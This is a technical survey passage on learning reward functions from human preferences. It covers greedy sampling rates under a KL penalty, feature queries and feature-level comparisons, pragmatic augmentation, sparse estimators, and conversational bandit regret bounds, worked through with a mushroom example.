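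Because of this smoothness, small errors in the estimate reduce the value only slightly. Suppose there are two options, $\pi_0$ gives each a probability of 0.5, $\eta=1$, and the first is better by 0.1. The best policy picks the first with probability 0.525. If the learner instead estimates that the second is better by 0.1, an error of 0.2 in the gap, it picks the first with probability 0.475. The value falls by only 0.005, whereas a greedy learner without a penalty would lose the full 0.1. If the error is half as large, so that the options appear tied, the value falls by about 0.00125, a quarter as much.

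The loss is thus proportional to the square of the error. After $n$ answers the error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the loss is of order $1/n$. Reaching a loss of $\epsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ answers instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. In continued learning, the loss in round $t$ is of order $1/t$, so the total regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\log T$.

Earlier work obtained these rates with optimistic or pessimistic estimates. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learner can use the MLE itself. In each round of the online algorithm, the learner draws one option from the best policy under the current estimate and the other from $\pi_0$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy's probability for any option is at least $e^{-\eta}$ times that of $\pi_0$, whatever the estimate. The learner therefore keeps trying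 every option that $\pi_0$ would try, without an exploration bonus.

For fixed data, the number of comparisons that Wu and colleagues require is

$$n\ge\frac{6\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,C\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage coefficient $C$ is large if $\pi_0$ often produces options that are rare in the data. The result does not rescue the greedy choice in the four-option example, because $C$ is infinite for any reference policy that sometimes picks $a_4$, which the data never include.

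The factor in front grows exponentially with $\eta$, from about 120 at $\eta=1$ to about 1.8 million at $\eta=5$. At $\eta=1$ the penalty is strong, and the best policy multiplies the odds of the best option against the worst by at most $e\approx2.7$. The faster rate is therefore most useful for a learner that stays close to the reference policy. In simulations with six options and $\eta=1$, regret grew at a similar rate for greedy sampling and optimistic methods, although the total was slightly higher for greedy sampling.

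These rates also measure something different from the $d\sqrt T$ bounds. They compare against the best policy under the penalty, which in the two-option example picks the worse option 47.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues also count regret only for the policy that produces the first option. They leave out the second option, which always comes from $\pi_0$, although a guest would still have to eat it.

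## Asking about features and learning from the answers

In the earlier fitting example, the person's answer did not show why they preferred mushroom A to mushroom B, so the first gradient step gave the largest weight to colour, which the person ignores. A learner can find out the reason by asking the person to name the feature that mattered most, compare the options one feature at a time, or describe in words what mattered.

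### Naming the most important feature

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) studies how a self-driving car could learn its passenger's preferred driving style. The passenger watches two simulated drives, says which is better, and then answers a feature query by naming the feature most responsible for the preference.

To learn from the answer, the learner needs a model of which feature a person with weights $\theta$ would name. Basu and colleagues use a softmax, which turns a score for each feature into a probability:

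$$P(j\mid\theta,\Delta)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta_F\,\theta_j|\Delta_j|\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(\beta_F\,\theta_k|\Delta_k|\big)}.$$

A feature's score is its weight times the size of the difference between the options on that feature. The coefficient $\beta_F$ describes how reliably the person names the feature with the highest score. At $\beta_F=0$ the person names features at random, and as $\beta_F$ grows, the probability that they name the highest-scoring feature approaches 1.

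For the comparison itself, they use the Bradley-Terry model with its own reliability coefficient, $\beta_C$. They then multiply the two probabilities:

$$P(c,j\mid\theta,\Delta)=P(c\mid\theta,\Delta)\,P(j\mid\theta,\Delta),$$

where $c$ is the option the person prefers. The product treats the two answers as independent once $\theta$ is known. Someone who picks the wrong mushroom by mistake can therefore still name the right feature.

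The learner keeps a list of candidate weight vectors, each with a probability, and proceeds as follows.

1. **Predict.** For every question in a pool, it calculates the probability of each possible answer under each candidate. With $d$ features there are $2d$ answers, because the person picks one of two options and one of $d$ features.
2. **Choose.** It averages these probabilities over the candidates, which gives a predicted probability $p_a$ for each answer $a$. It asks the question with the largest expected volume removed, which simplifies to $1-\sum_a p_a^2$.
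3. **Update.** It multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the observed answer under that candidate, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The rule in step 2 has the same weakness as volume removal, described earlier. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that a comparison between identical options maximises the expected volume removed. Feature queries don't fix this. With two identical mushrooms and three features, each of the six answers has probability 1/6, which gives the highest possible score, 5/6. Expected information, which Basu and colleagues mention as an alternative, avoids the problem.

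### Negative weights in the printed formula

The formula above takes the absolute value of the difference but keeps the sign of the weight, so a feature with a negative weight gets a negative score, however much it matters. For A and B, with $\beta_F=1$, the formula gives smell a probability of 0.84, colour 0.11 and height 0.04. Under this formula, the person is more likely to name colour, which has no effect on the reward, than height, which has a large one.

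Comparing B = (1, 0, 2) with C = (1, 1, 1) shows how this affects learning. The two smell the same and colour is irrelevant, so height is the only reason to prefer B. Suppose the learner already knows the other weights and assigns equal probability to height weights of −1 (the correct value) and +1. The person prefers B and names height. The table shows how the learner's belief changes under different models of the feature answer, with both reliability coefficients set to 1.

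| Model of the feature answer | Chance of naming height if its weight is −1 | If its weight is +1 | Belief in −1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (comparison only) | – | – | 0.73 |
| Score $\theta_j\lvert\Delta_j\rvert$, as printed | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Score $\lvert\theta_j\Delta_j\rvert$ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Score $\theta_j\Delta_j$, with Δ as preferred minus rejected | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

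The printed formula gives the learner the wrong sign for the weight even when the person answers correctly. The result also depends on how the feature is coded, which is arbitrary. If the learner recorded shortness instead of height, the weight would be +1 and the formula would work.

The mistake may be only in the printed equation, because the formula Basu and colleagues use to estimate $\beta_F$ from a pilot study has the absolute value around the whole product, as in the third row. The two versions agree if no weight is negative. But one of the paper's driving features increases as the car nears the edge of the road, and most people would presumably give that a negative weight.

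The third row corrects the error, but the feature answer reveals only how much height matters, so the learner has to get the sign from the comparison. The fourth row uses the comparison to interpret the feature answer. Since the person chose B, the feature they name probably counted in B's favour, and B is the shorter mushroom. Basu and colleagues mention an alternative of this kind, in which people are likely to name a feature only if its sign fits the choice. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) uses a signed score to simulate people who comment on a robot's movements. The score is a feature's weight times the difference in that feature between the best movement and the one shown, and the simulated person tends to comment on the feature with the highest score.

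The signed score also makes fitting easier. Its negative log-likelihood is convex in $\theta$, as it is for comparisons, so gradient descent can find the best weights. With $|\theta_j\Delta_j|$ the loss is not convex, and a gradient method can converge to a weight with the wrong sign. Checking a fixed list of candidate weights avoids this problem but becomes impractical when there are many features.

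### Allowing "I don't know"

A person may be unable to say which feature mattered most, especially if several contributed about equally. Basu and colleagues therefore allow "I don't know" as an answer to the feature query, in which case the learner updates on the comparison alone.

They also model a person as skipping the feature query when every feature's probability of being named is within $\epsilon$ of $1/d$. A pilot study gave $\epsilon=0.066$, so with seven driving features, the modeled person skips when all the probabilities are between 0.077 and 0.209. The learner can use this model in step 2 to avoid questions that the person would probably skip.

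In Basu and colleagues' simulations, letting people skip improved learning, but using the model to choose questions made it much worse, about as bad as having no feature queries. They suspect that volume removal works badly with the model. One possible reason is that the rule favours feature queries that people can barely answer over useful comparisons. If the person is certain to skip the feature query, only the two answers to the comparison remain, and the score can't exceed 0.5. A question just outside the skipping range can score nearly $1-1/14=0.93$, even if its answers are almost random.

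A skip is evidence that the features contributed about equally, but the learner doesn't use it. Updating on skips with the skipping model would be risky, because the model's probabilities are all 0 or 1. If the person skipped a question for another reason, such as boredom, the learner could permanently rule out the true weights.

### Comparing one feature at a time

Peng and colleagues ask about every feature separately. After choosing between two mushrooms, the person says which has the better smell, which has the better height, and so on. With six features, each pair of mushrooms yields seven answers.

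In the simplest version for a linear reward, feature $j$ contributes $\theta_j\Delta_j$ to the reward gap, and the person prefers the first option on that feature with probability $\sigma(\theta_j\Delta_j)$. Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if the person prefers the first option of pair $i$ on feature $j$, and 0 if they prefer the second. The feature loss is

$$\ell_{\text{feat}}(\theta)=-\sum_i\sum_j\Big[z_{ij}\log\sigma(\theta_j\Delta_{ij})+(1-z_{ij})\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta_j\Delta_{ij})\big)\Big],$$

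and the learner minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\ell_{\text{joint}}(\theta)=(1-\beta)\,\ell_{\text{comp}}(\theta)+\beta\,\ell_{\text{feat}}(\theta).$$

$\ell_{\text{comp}}$ is the usual logistic loss for comparisons, summed over pairs, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Peng and colleagues tried a range of values and found that 0.5 consistently worked best. This value is natural because it gives every answer the same weight. If all the answers were independent and followed the model, minimising the joint loss at $\beta=0.5$ would be the same as maximum likelihood. For six-feature mushrooms, the feature answers together then have six times the weight of the comparison.

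Each term of the feature loss involves only one weight, so the learner doesn't have to infer which feature caused the preference. If the weights start again at $\theta=(0,0,0)$ and the person prefers A to B, where $\Delta=(1,1,-2)$, the comparison alone moves them to $(0.5,\,0.5,\,-1)$. If the person also prefers A's smell and B's height and has no preference on colour, the feature answers alone move the weights to $(0.5,\,-0.5,\,0)$, which has the right sign for every weight. The joint loss with $\beta=0.5$ gives the average of the two, $(0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)$. After the second pair, B and C, the joint estimate is $(0.5,\,-0.56,\,-0.13)$, compared with $(0.5,\,-0.32,\,-0.18)$ from the comparisons alone.

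Feature answers can also separate features that always change together, which comparisons cannot do. For example, if smell and height always change together, asking about each separately can show that the person likes one and dislikes the other.

This calculation needed a way to record "no preference", which the loss of Peng and colleagues lacks. Their simulated person returns 1 for preferring the first option and −1 otherwise, so a tie on colour would count as a preference for the second mushroom. If the order of the mushrooms is random, these errors cancel out on average, but they add noise. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) also uses Bradley-Terry comparisons of single features and lets people answer that the two are equal, which it records as 0.5. With $z_{ij}=0.5$, the loss is smallest when $\theta_j\Delta_{ij}=0$, so the answer pulls that feature's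 weight towards zero.

A harder problem is that answers about single features may reveal only the signs of the weights. Under the formula, a person with weights (2, −1, 0) gets a one-step difference in smell wrong 12% of the time and a one-step difference in height wrong 27% of the time, and the learner infers from this that smell matters more. But someone who knows they dislike tall mushrooms will probably say so every time. Their answers about single features would be the same if their weights were (1, −1, 0). Those weights would make A and B equally good, but this person prefers A. The learner then has to use the comparisons to work out how much extra height the person will accept for a better smell.

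In Peng and colleagues' implementation, each feature has its own predictor, which learns how good each value of that feature is. A final layer combines the predictors' outputs into a reward. The feature answers can therefore show that a pleasant smell is better than a neutral one, while the comparisons determine how much weight smell gets in the reward.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) found a related problem when they told people which features to attend to in a comparison. The robot quickly learned about those features from the answers, but not how to weigh them against the rest. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse.

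### Swapping the features nobody mentioned

Answering a question about every feature is tedious, so Peng and colleagues also try to learn from what people leave out. They call this approach pragmatic, after the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers imply. For example, if someone explains a choice by smell and height, a listener will assume that colour didn't matter.

The procedure, pragmatic augmentation, turns this assumption into extra training data.

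1. The person chooses between two options and describes in words which features were important.
2. The learner translates the description into a list of named features. For descriptions of flight preferences, Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the text and the full list of eight features, and it marked each feature as relevant or not.
3. For every combination of unnamed features, the learner copies the pair, swaps the values of those features between the two options, and keeps the person's answer.
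4. It fits the reward to the original pairs and the copies together.

Peng and colleagues give an example with two features. A person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) and says that the first feature, perhaps the amount of poison, was the reason. Swapping the second feature's values between the options gives (0, 2) and (10, 1), and the learner records that the person prefers (0, 2). If the options differ on $m$ features the person didn't name, swapping those values in every combination gives $2^m-1$ new pairs, so naming one of six features gives up to 31.

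The paper gives the algorithm twice, and the longer version in the appendix is the one to implement because it starts each copy from the original pair. The short version keeps the swaps from one combination when it begins the next. The longer version uses separate indices for the two options, but both must refer to the same feature. Otherwise, the code could swap one option's smell with the other's height.

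### Why swapping pushes weights towards zero

Let $\Delta$ be the features of the preferred option minus those of the rejected one. Swapping an unnamed feature reverses the sign of its entry in $\Delta$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Averaged over the original pair and all its copies, the loss is

$$\bar\ell(\theta)=\frac1{2^m}\sum_{S}\log\!\big(1+e^{-\theta^\top S\Delta}\big),$$

where each $S$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for every named feature and either 1 or −1 for each unnamed one. The sum runs over all such choices.

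Reversing the sign of one unnamed weight, $\theta_j$, has the same effect on $\theta^\top S\Delta$ as reversing the $j$th sign in $S$. The sum already includes both signs, so this only reorders its terms, and the loss is the same at $\theta_j$ and $-\theta_j$. The loss is also convex, so its value at the midpoint, zero, is no higher than at either end. The best value of $\theta_j$ for this answer is therefore zero, whatever the other weights are.

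An approximation shows how strong the pull is. If $a$ is the part of the reward gap that comes from the named features, then for small unnamed weights

$$\bar\ell(\theta)\approx\log(1+e^{-a})+\tfrac12\,\sigma'(a)\sum_{j\text{ unnamed}}\theta_j^2\Delta_j^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary loss with the unnamed features left out. The second penalises the weights on those features, much as regularisation penalises large weights. This penalty is greatest for features on which the options differ widely, and it is close to zero when the named features already make the answer almost certain.

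Suppose the person prefers A to B and names smell and height. The original pair has $\Delta=(1,1,-2)$. Swapping colour gives (2, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 0), with $\Delta=(1,1,2)$. The average gradient step from zero is

$$\tfrac12\big[0.5\times(1,1,-2)+0.5\times(1,1,2)\big]=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0).$$

The colour weight now stays at zero, instead of becoming the largest of the three. The height weight still has the wrong sign, because the person named height without saying whether tall or short is better. If the person then prefers B to C and names height, the next step changes the weights to $(0.5,\,-0.12,\,0)$. Adding feature-level comparisons would correct the sign sooner, which is one reason to combine the two methods, as Peng and colleagues do.

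The copies express an assumption about the answer already given and add no new information about which mushroom the person would choose. Peng and colleagues' algorithm still adds them to the dataset as ordinary comparisons, so one answer can count as 32 comparisons. Standard errors calculated in the usual way would then be too small by a factor of up to $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$. Answers that name few features would also dominate the fit, because they generate the most copies, while an answer that names all six features generates none. Dividing the weight of each row by the number of rows from the same answer, as in the average above, avoids both problems.

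### Irrelevant here or irrelevant everywhere

Peng and colleagues distinguish two interpretations of a person not naming a feature. The feature might be irrelevant to the person in general, or irrelevant only to this choice between these particular values. Under the first interpretation, the learner could give the unnamed features any possible values and keep the label. They choose the second because it is more cautious, and swap only the values that appear in the pair.

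The difference is large when the two options share a value. B and C have the same smell, so a person who prefers B will explain the choice by height and has no reason to mention smell. Swapping two equal values changes nothing, so the learner draws no conclusion about smell. Under the general reading, the learner could change B's smell to 0 and C's to 2 and still record B as the better mushroom. With the true weights, the altered B is worth 0 and the altered C 3, so the recorded answer would be wrong 95% of the time. The general reading also produces far more data: with one named feature out of six and three values each, it allows $9^5=59{,}049$ versions of a pair, compared with at most 32 from swapping.

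But a linear reward has only one weight per feature, which applies to every pair. Once the swaps move the height weight towards zero for one pair, height counts for less in all of them. This happens even under the narrow reading, which only limits which pairs move the weight.

### What the methods assume

All three methods need a list of features that people recognise and the learner can measure. With free descriptions, the learner also has to match the person's words to the right features, which Peng and colleagues assume is possible but acknowledge is difficult in practice. Swapping also requires that one feature can change while everything else stays the same. The heights of two mushrooms in a table are easy to swap, but Peng and colleagues point out that the toxicity of two pieces of text is not.

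The methods also assume that the reward is separable, meaning that it is a sum of contributions from individual features. The person from the first section who prefers footballs to basketballs as such breaks this assumption. Asked about each feature, this person would say "no preference" every time. Those answers would pull every weight towards zero, while the comparison would pull the weights away from it. Augmentation does even worse. Since the person names no feature, one of the copies swaps all of them, which turns each ball into the other. The learner keeps the label, so it records a preference for the basketball. This copy contradicts the original answer, and the best fit sets all weights to zero and gives each ball a probability of 0.5 of being preferred.

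A milder failure occurs when the value of one feature depends on another. If someone likes tall mushrooms only when they smell pleasant, "which height do you prefer?" has no single answer. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* addresses some of these cases. The person says in which of two situations a given feature is better respected, and the learner fits a version of that feature that varies with the context.

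Augmentation depends most heavily on the assumption that features a person doesn't name are irrelevant. Whether this is reasonable depends on how the question is worded. Peng and colleagues ask which features were important, so a cooperative person will list all of them. Basu and colleagues ask for the single most important feature, so the person has to leave out the others. Under their softmax model, an unnamed feature probably contributed less than the named one, but it can still have contributed a lot.

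Applying the swaps to answers of the second kind would cause an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose every pair differs by one step in both smell and height, and the person always names smell because it contributes twice as much. The swaps then set the height weight to zero, and the estimate approaches (1.67, 0) instead of (2, −1). The learner would never learn which of two equally fragrant mushrooms to pick. Adding some pairs with equal smell would help, because the person would name height for those.

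Yang and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from what a person doesn't mention. When a person tells a robot to move farther from the stove, the learner assumes that this change would improve the robot's movement more than the other changes the person could have asked for, but the other features may still matter.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) let people tick reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path" after each comparison, and record every unticked reason as a zero. A neural network learns to predict both the preference and the reasons from a shared hidden layer. The reasons affect the reward only through that layer, so they would have no effect on a linear reward with fixed features. In a simulated navigation task, adding reasons to the comparisons raised the robot's success rate, but adding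 a penalty on large and rapidly changing rewards instead raised it more.

People may also leave out a feature because they didn't think about it. Merker and colleagues distinguish these neglected features from irrelevant ones. Their robot first learns from demonstrations and sorts the features into those the person demonstrated well, those the person neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It identifies neglected features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations and uses a language model to judge which features are irrelevant. Only an irrelevant feature starts with a weight near zero. For a neglected feature, the robot discards what it inferred from the demonstrations, treats every weight as equally plausible, and focuses its questions on that feature.

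Wrongly reading meaning into silence may be worse than missing an intended hint. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in a general game where a person and a robot have the same goal, a robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for deliberate teaching always does worse than one that makes the opposite mistake. The proof doesn't deal specifically with unnamed features, but pragmatic augmentation carries the same risk if the person wasn't trying to give a complete explanation.

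A learner could ask which features were irrelevant instead of inferring it. Peng and colleagues decided against this because the question seemed redundant and the list of irrelevant features could be long. It would take less effort to ask only about features that the person has never named and on which the options differed widely, since the swaps affect those weights most.

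## How much feature information can save in theory

Peng and colleagues test their methods in experiments but do not prove how many answers the methods need. Much of the theory can be pieced together from the Fisher information in each kind of answer, results on rewards with few non-zero weights, and work on recommender systems that ask users about topics.

### Information per pair and information per answer

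For mushrooms A and B, $\Delta=(1,1,-2)$ and the reward gap is 1. One comparison of the two gives the Fisher information

$$0.197\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-2\\1&1&-2\\-2&-2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row is a multiple of $(1,1,-2)$, so the matrix has rank one. The answer gives information only about $\theta_1+\theta_2-2\theta_3$. It cannot distinguish the true weights $(2,-1,0)$ from $(0,1,0)$, because that sum is 1 for both. The learner needs at least three different pairs to identify three weights.

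Three feature-level comparisons of the same two mushrooms give a different matrix. If the person answers according to $\sigma(\theta_j\Delta_j)$, each answer concerns one weight, and together the three give

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.105&0&0\\0&0.197&0\\0&0&1.00\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has full rank, so a single pair already says something about every weight.

The total amount of information is about the same, since the diagonal entries add up to 1.18 for the one comparison and 1.30 for the three feature answers. In general, if preferences are weak enough for $\sigma'$ to be about 1/4, $n$ comparisons give information $\frac n4\Sigma$, while answers about every feature of the same $n$ pairs give $\frac n4$ times the diagonal of $\Sigma$. When the features vary independently, $\Sigma$ is diagonal and the two amounts are equal. It then takes $d$ feature answers to match one comparison, because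 a comparison tests all $d$ weights at once.

Feature answers help somewhat more when preferences are stronger, because the gap on one feature is usually smaller than the gap between whole options, so it causes less saturation. The table gives the large-sample formula's results for pairs drawn at random from the 27 mushrooms, with a target total squared error of 0.1.

| Answers collected about each pair | Pairs needed | Answers needed |
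|---|---|---|
| The comparison | 310 | 310 |
| Three feature-level comparisons | 250 | 740 |
| All four | 130 | 510 |

Asking about every feature cuts the number of pairs by more than half but raises the number of answers by nearly two thirds, from 310 to 510. Skipping the features on which two mushrooms match would lower the total to about 380, which is still more than 310. Feature-level comparisons therefore save effort only if they are easier than comparing a new pair. Without skipping, each must take less than about half the effort. That seems plausible when the person has just read two long responses, and less so when a new pair is just two more pictures.

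With more features, the trade-off becomes more extreme. Suppose there are 100 features, all with a weight of 1, and the two options differ by one step on each feature, up or down at random. The reward gap is often around 10, and at that size a comparison gives the learner almost no information. Asking 100 feature questions about each pair instead of one comparison reduces the number of pairs needed by a factor of 6.5 but multiplies the number of answers by 15.

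Even with the same number of answers, feature-level comparisons can give a smaller error than ordinary comparisons if the features in the available pairs are strongly correlated. For example, two features might change by one step in the same direction in 95% of pairs and in opposite directions in the rest. If preferences are weak, the total squared error after $m$ answers is then about $42/m$ for ordinary comparisons and $16/m$ for feature-level comparisons. As the correlation approaches 1, the error for ordinary comparisons grows without limit, while the error for feature-level comparisons stays the same.

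All of this assumes that people are as noisy about single features as the formula implies. If they never make mistakes, asking about the same feature again adds no information.

### The cost of finding the relevant features

The calculations so far treat every weight as unknown, but many people probably care about only a few features. Yao and colleagues examine the case in which at most $k$ of the $d$ weights are non-zero. This restriction lowers the best achievable rate for the squared error from $d/n$ to

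$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}.$$

For $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 46. The number of comparisons needed for a given error scales with this quantity instead of with $d$, so it falls by a factor of about 22, up to constants.

The logarithmic factor comes from having to find out which features matter. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to pick 10 features out of 1,000, so identifying the right set takes about 78 bits, and each comparison supplies at most one. In general, identifying $k$ features out of $d$ takes roughly $k\log(d/k)$ bits. Once the set is known, estimating the $k$ weights takes only on the order of $k$ more comparisons.

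The lower bound holds for any method that uses only comparisons, provided that $k$ is at most an eighth of the rank of $\Sigma$ and $n is large enough. The exact bound has the rank of $\Sigma$ in place of $d$ in the formula above, so it is lower if, for example, 1,000 features vary in only 100 independent directions.

The $\ell_0$ estimator achieves the optimal rate. It fits the weights by maximum likelihood for every possible set of $k$ features and keeps the set under which the answers are most probable. This requires knowing $k$, and the pairs must vary enough to identify the weights of any $2k$ features. The search is also impractical, since trying every set of 10 features out of 1,000 would take about 8 billion years at a million fits per second.

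The $\ell_1$ estimator is the practical substitute. It minimises

$$\ell(\theta)+\beta\sum_{j=1}^d|\theta_j|,$$

which is convex and does not require knowing $k$. The penalty has a slope of $\beta$ on either side of zero, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it would reduce the loss $\ell$ at a rate greater than $\beta$. Noise in the answers makes the loss slope slightly even for irrelevant features. Each such slope is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the largest of $d$ of them is of order $\sqrt{\log d/n}$. If $\beta$ is a little above that, most irrelevant weights stay at zero. The relevant ones shrink too, which is the main drawback.

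Yao and colleagues prove two rates for this estimator. The slow rate, $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, needs no condition on $\Sigma$, while the fast rate, $k\log d/n$, is close to optimal but needs a restricted eigenvalue condition. This condition requires that, for any weight vector concentrated on at most $k$ features, the average squared reward gap in the data is at least half the vector's squared length. A vector is concentrated on a set of features if its absolute weights outside the set add up to at most three times those inside. The condition fails if two features always change together, because a vector with weights of 1 and −1 on those features and 0 elsewhere gives a reward gap of zero for every pair in the data.

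The theorem doesn't establish the fast rate for large $d$ and weights of a fixed size, because the constants in its bound grow with $d$. Applied to one feature at a time, the condition requires every diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ to be at least 1/2, so the average squared length of $\Delta$ must be at least $d/2$. With 1,000 features, some feature difference must then have a length of at least 22. The paper treats the maximum length as a fixed constant, but the bound contains a saturation factor that grows exponentially with that length unless the weights shrink. In the paper's simulation with 100 features, the $\ell_1$ estimator was, as expected, more accurate than the plain MLE, especially when few weights were non-zero and when comparisons were scarce.

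### What naming the features is worth

If a person names the ten features that matter, the learner can drop the other 990 and fit ten weights by ordinary maximum likelihood, which gives a rate of $k/n$. The table shows what each rate implies for a squared error of 0.1 with $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$. The table omits constants, which differ between methods, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Rate | Comparisons needed |
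|---|---|---|
| Plain MLE, all features | $d/n$ | 10,000 |
| $\ell_1$ estimator, slow rate | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 6,900 |
| $\ell_1$ estimator, fast rate | $k\log d/n$ | 690 |
| $\ell_0$ estimator | $k\log(d/k)/n$ | 460 |
| MLE on the named features | $k/n$ | 100 |

Naming the features saves a factor of 100 compared with the plain MLE, but only 4.6 compared with the best sparse estimator and 6.9 compared with the $\ell_1$ estimator at its fast rate. The apparent value of feature information therefore depends largely on the baseline. An experiment that uses only the plain MLE as a baseline may attribute to feature information a saving that a penalty on the weights would achieve without asking the person about features.

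The advantage over a sparse estimator grows slowly with the number of features, and is only a factor of 11.5 when ten of a million features matter. The advantage is larger if the data support only the slow rate, because the number of comparisons needed for a squared error of $\epsilon$ is then proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$. For squared errors below about 0.07, the slow-rate guarantee is weaker than the one for the plain MLE. A person therefore helps most when features overlap so much that it is hard to identify the relevant ones algorithmically.

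Feature information saves few comparisons when there are few features. In the three-feature mushroom task, knowing that colour is irrelevant reduces the number of comparisons needed from about 310 to 250. In the six-feature version that Peng and colleagues use, naming features can reduce the number by at most a factor of 6 relative to the plain MLE, and only if the person cares about just one feature.

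Pragmatic augmentation reaches the $k/n$ rate under ideal conditions. If every description names exactly the $k$ relevant features, and each answer counts equally however many copies it generates, the swaps set all the other weights to zero and leave the ordinary loss on the $k$ named features. The learner would get the same estimate with far less computation by deleting the other features and making no copies. For a linear reward, augmentation can give a different estimate from deletion only if descriptions vary from one answer to the next.

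Deleting features is risky if the person forgets one. With independent features that differ by one step in either direction, leaving out a feature with weight $w$ adds about $w^2$ to the squared error, and further comparisons of the same kind do not remove it. The squared error cannot reach a target of 0.1 if the missing weight is larger than about 0.32. A more cautious method could keep all the features and apply the $\ell_1$ penalty only to the unnamed ones. Since $\beta$ shrinks as the data grow, a forgotten feature could still enter the estimate once enough answers gave evidence for it.

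The question also has to elicit the whole set of features that matter, because someone who names only the most important feature each time reveals the set gradually. If ten features are equally important and each answer names one of them at random, it takes about 29 answers on average for all ten to come up, and even then the learner can't be sure there isn't an eleventh.

Whether sparsity helps depends on what the learner fits. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) constructs a task in which the true reward has only $k$ non-zero weights but DPO's error is still at least of order $d/n$. Fitting the reward first achieves the sparse rates in the same task. The paper attributes the difference to DPO distorting the structure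 of the reward. This example shows that having few relevant features doesn't make every training method more efficient, though one constructed task doesn't show that DPO fails to benefit in general.

### Recommender systems that ask about key terms

Bandit theorists have proved regret bounds for a related kind of question. *Conversational Contextual Bandit* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that recommends an item in each round and observes a numerical reward, such as a click. The system also occasionally asks about a key term, a topic or category that covers many items. For example, a news service might ask whether the user is interested in basketball. The feature vector of a key term is a weighted average of the vectors of its items, and the expected answer is the inner product of that vector with $\theta$.

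A key-term answer is therefore another noisy measurement of $\theta$, along a direction that recommendations may have covered poorly. It does not identify which weights are zero, so none of the bounds below includes the saving from replacing $d$ with $k$.

Later algorithms change how the system picks its questions or what form the answers take. *Efficient Explorative Key-term Selection Strategies for Conversational Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces ConLinUCB, and *Leveraging the Power of Conversations* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLiSK and CLiME. ConDuel (Yang and co-authors, 2024) replaces numerical answers with comparisons of items and of key terms. HyConUCB, from *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (Zou, Zeng and Zuo, 2026), keeps clicks for items but asks users to compare key terms, such as comedies and horror films.

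The table gives the leading term of each regret bound over $T$ rounds, without constants. In the last three rows, the probability of a click is a curved function of the reward, such as $\sigma$, and $s$ is the average slope of that curve at the best items. The bounds in these three rows also omit logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Leading term | Proven gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, no questions | $d\sqrt T\log T$ | – |
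| ConUCB | $d\sqrt T\log T$ | A constant factor |
| ConLinUCB-BS | $d\sqrt{T\log T}$ | A factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ |
| CLiSK and CLiME | $\sqrt{dT\log T}$ | A factor of $\sqrt d$, with a condition |
| Clicks only, no questions | $d\sqrt{sT}$ | – |
| ConDuel, adapted to clicks | $\kappa d\sqrt{sT}$ | None |
| HyConUCB | $d\sqrt{sT/(1+\eta/\bar v)}$ | A constant factor |

The bound for ConUCB, the original algorithm of Zhang, Xie and colleagues, replaces $\sqrt{d\log T}$ with the smaller $\sqrt{d+\log T}$ in one term but keeps $\sqrt{d\log T}$ in another. With 50 features, 5,000 rounds and equal weight on the two kinds of feedback, the main factor in the bound falls by about 18%.

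ConLinUCB combines both kinds of feedback in one regression. In the BS version, the system asks about key terms drawn at random from a set of $d$ that spans every direction. Information about each direction then grows steadily with the number of rounds, which removes a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$, or about 2.9 after 5,000 rounds. However, the proof covers only rounds after a warm-up. With 50 features and 95% confidence, the formula gives a warm-up of at least 12 million rounds, even if the key terms are spread perfectly evenly. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments for 1,000 to 5,000 rounds.

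The $\sqrt d$ in the fourth row would improve the rate itself, but it depends on asking more questions per round as $d$ grows. CLiME asks enough questions to keep every eigenvalue of the information matrix above $\alpha t$ after $t$ rounds, for a constant $\alpha$. Each recommendation or question has a feature vector of length 1, so it adds 1 to the sum of the $d$ eigenvalues. Keeping all of them above $\alpha t$ therefore takes about $\alpha dt$ answers, or $\alpha d-1$ questions per round on top of the recommendation. If the number of questions per round is fixed, $\alpha$ can be at most of order $1/d$, and the bound returns to $d\sqrt{T\log T}$.

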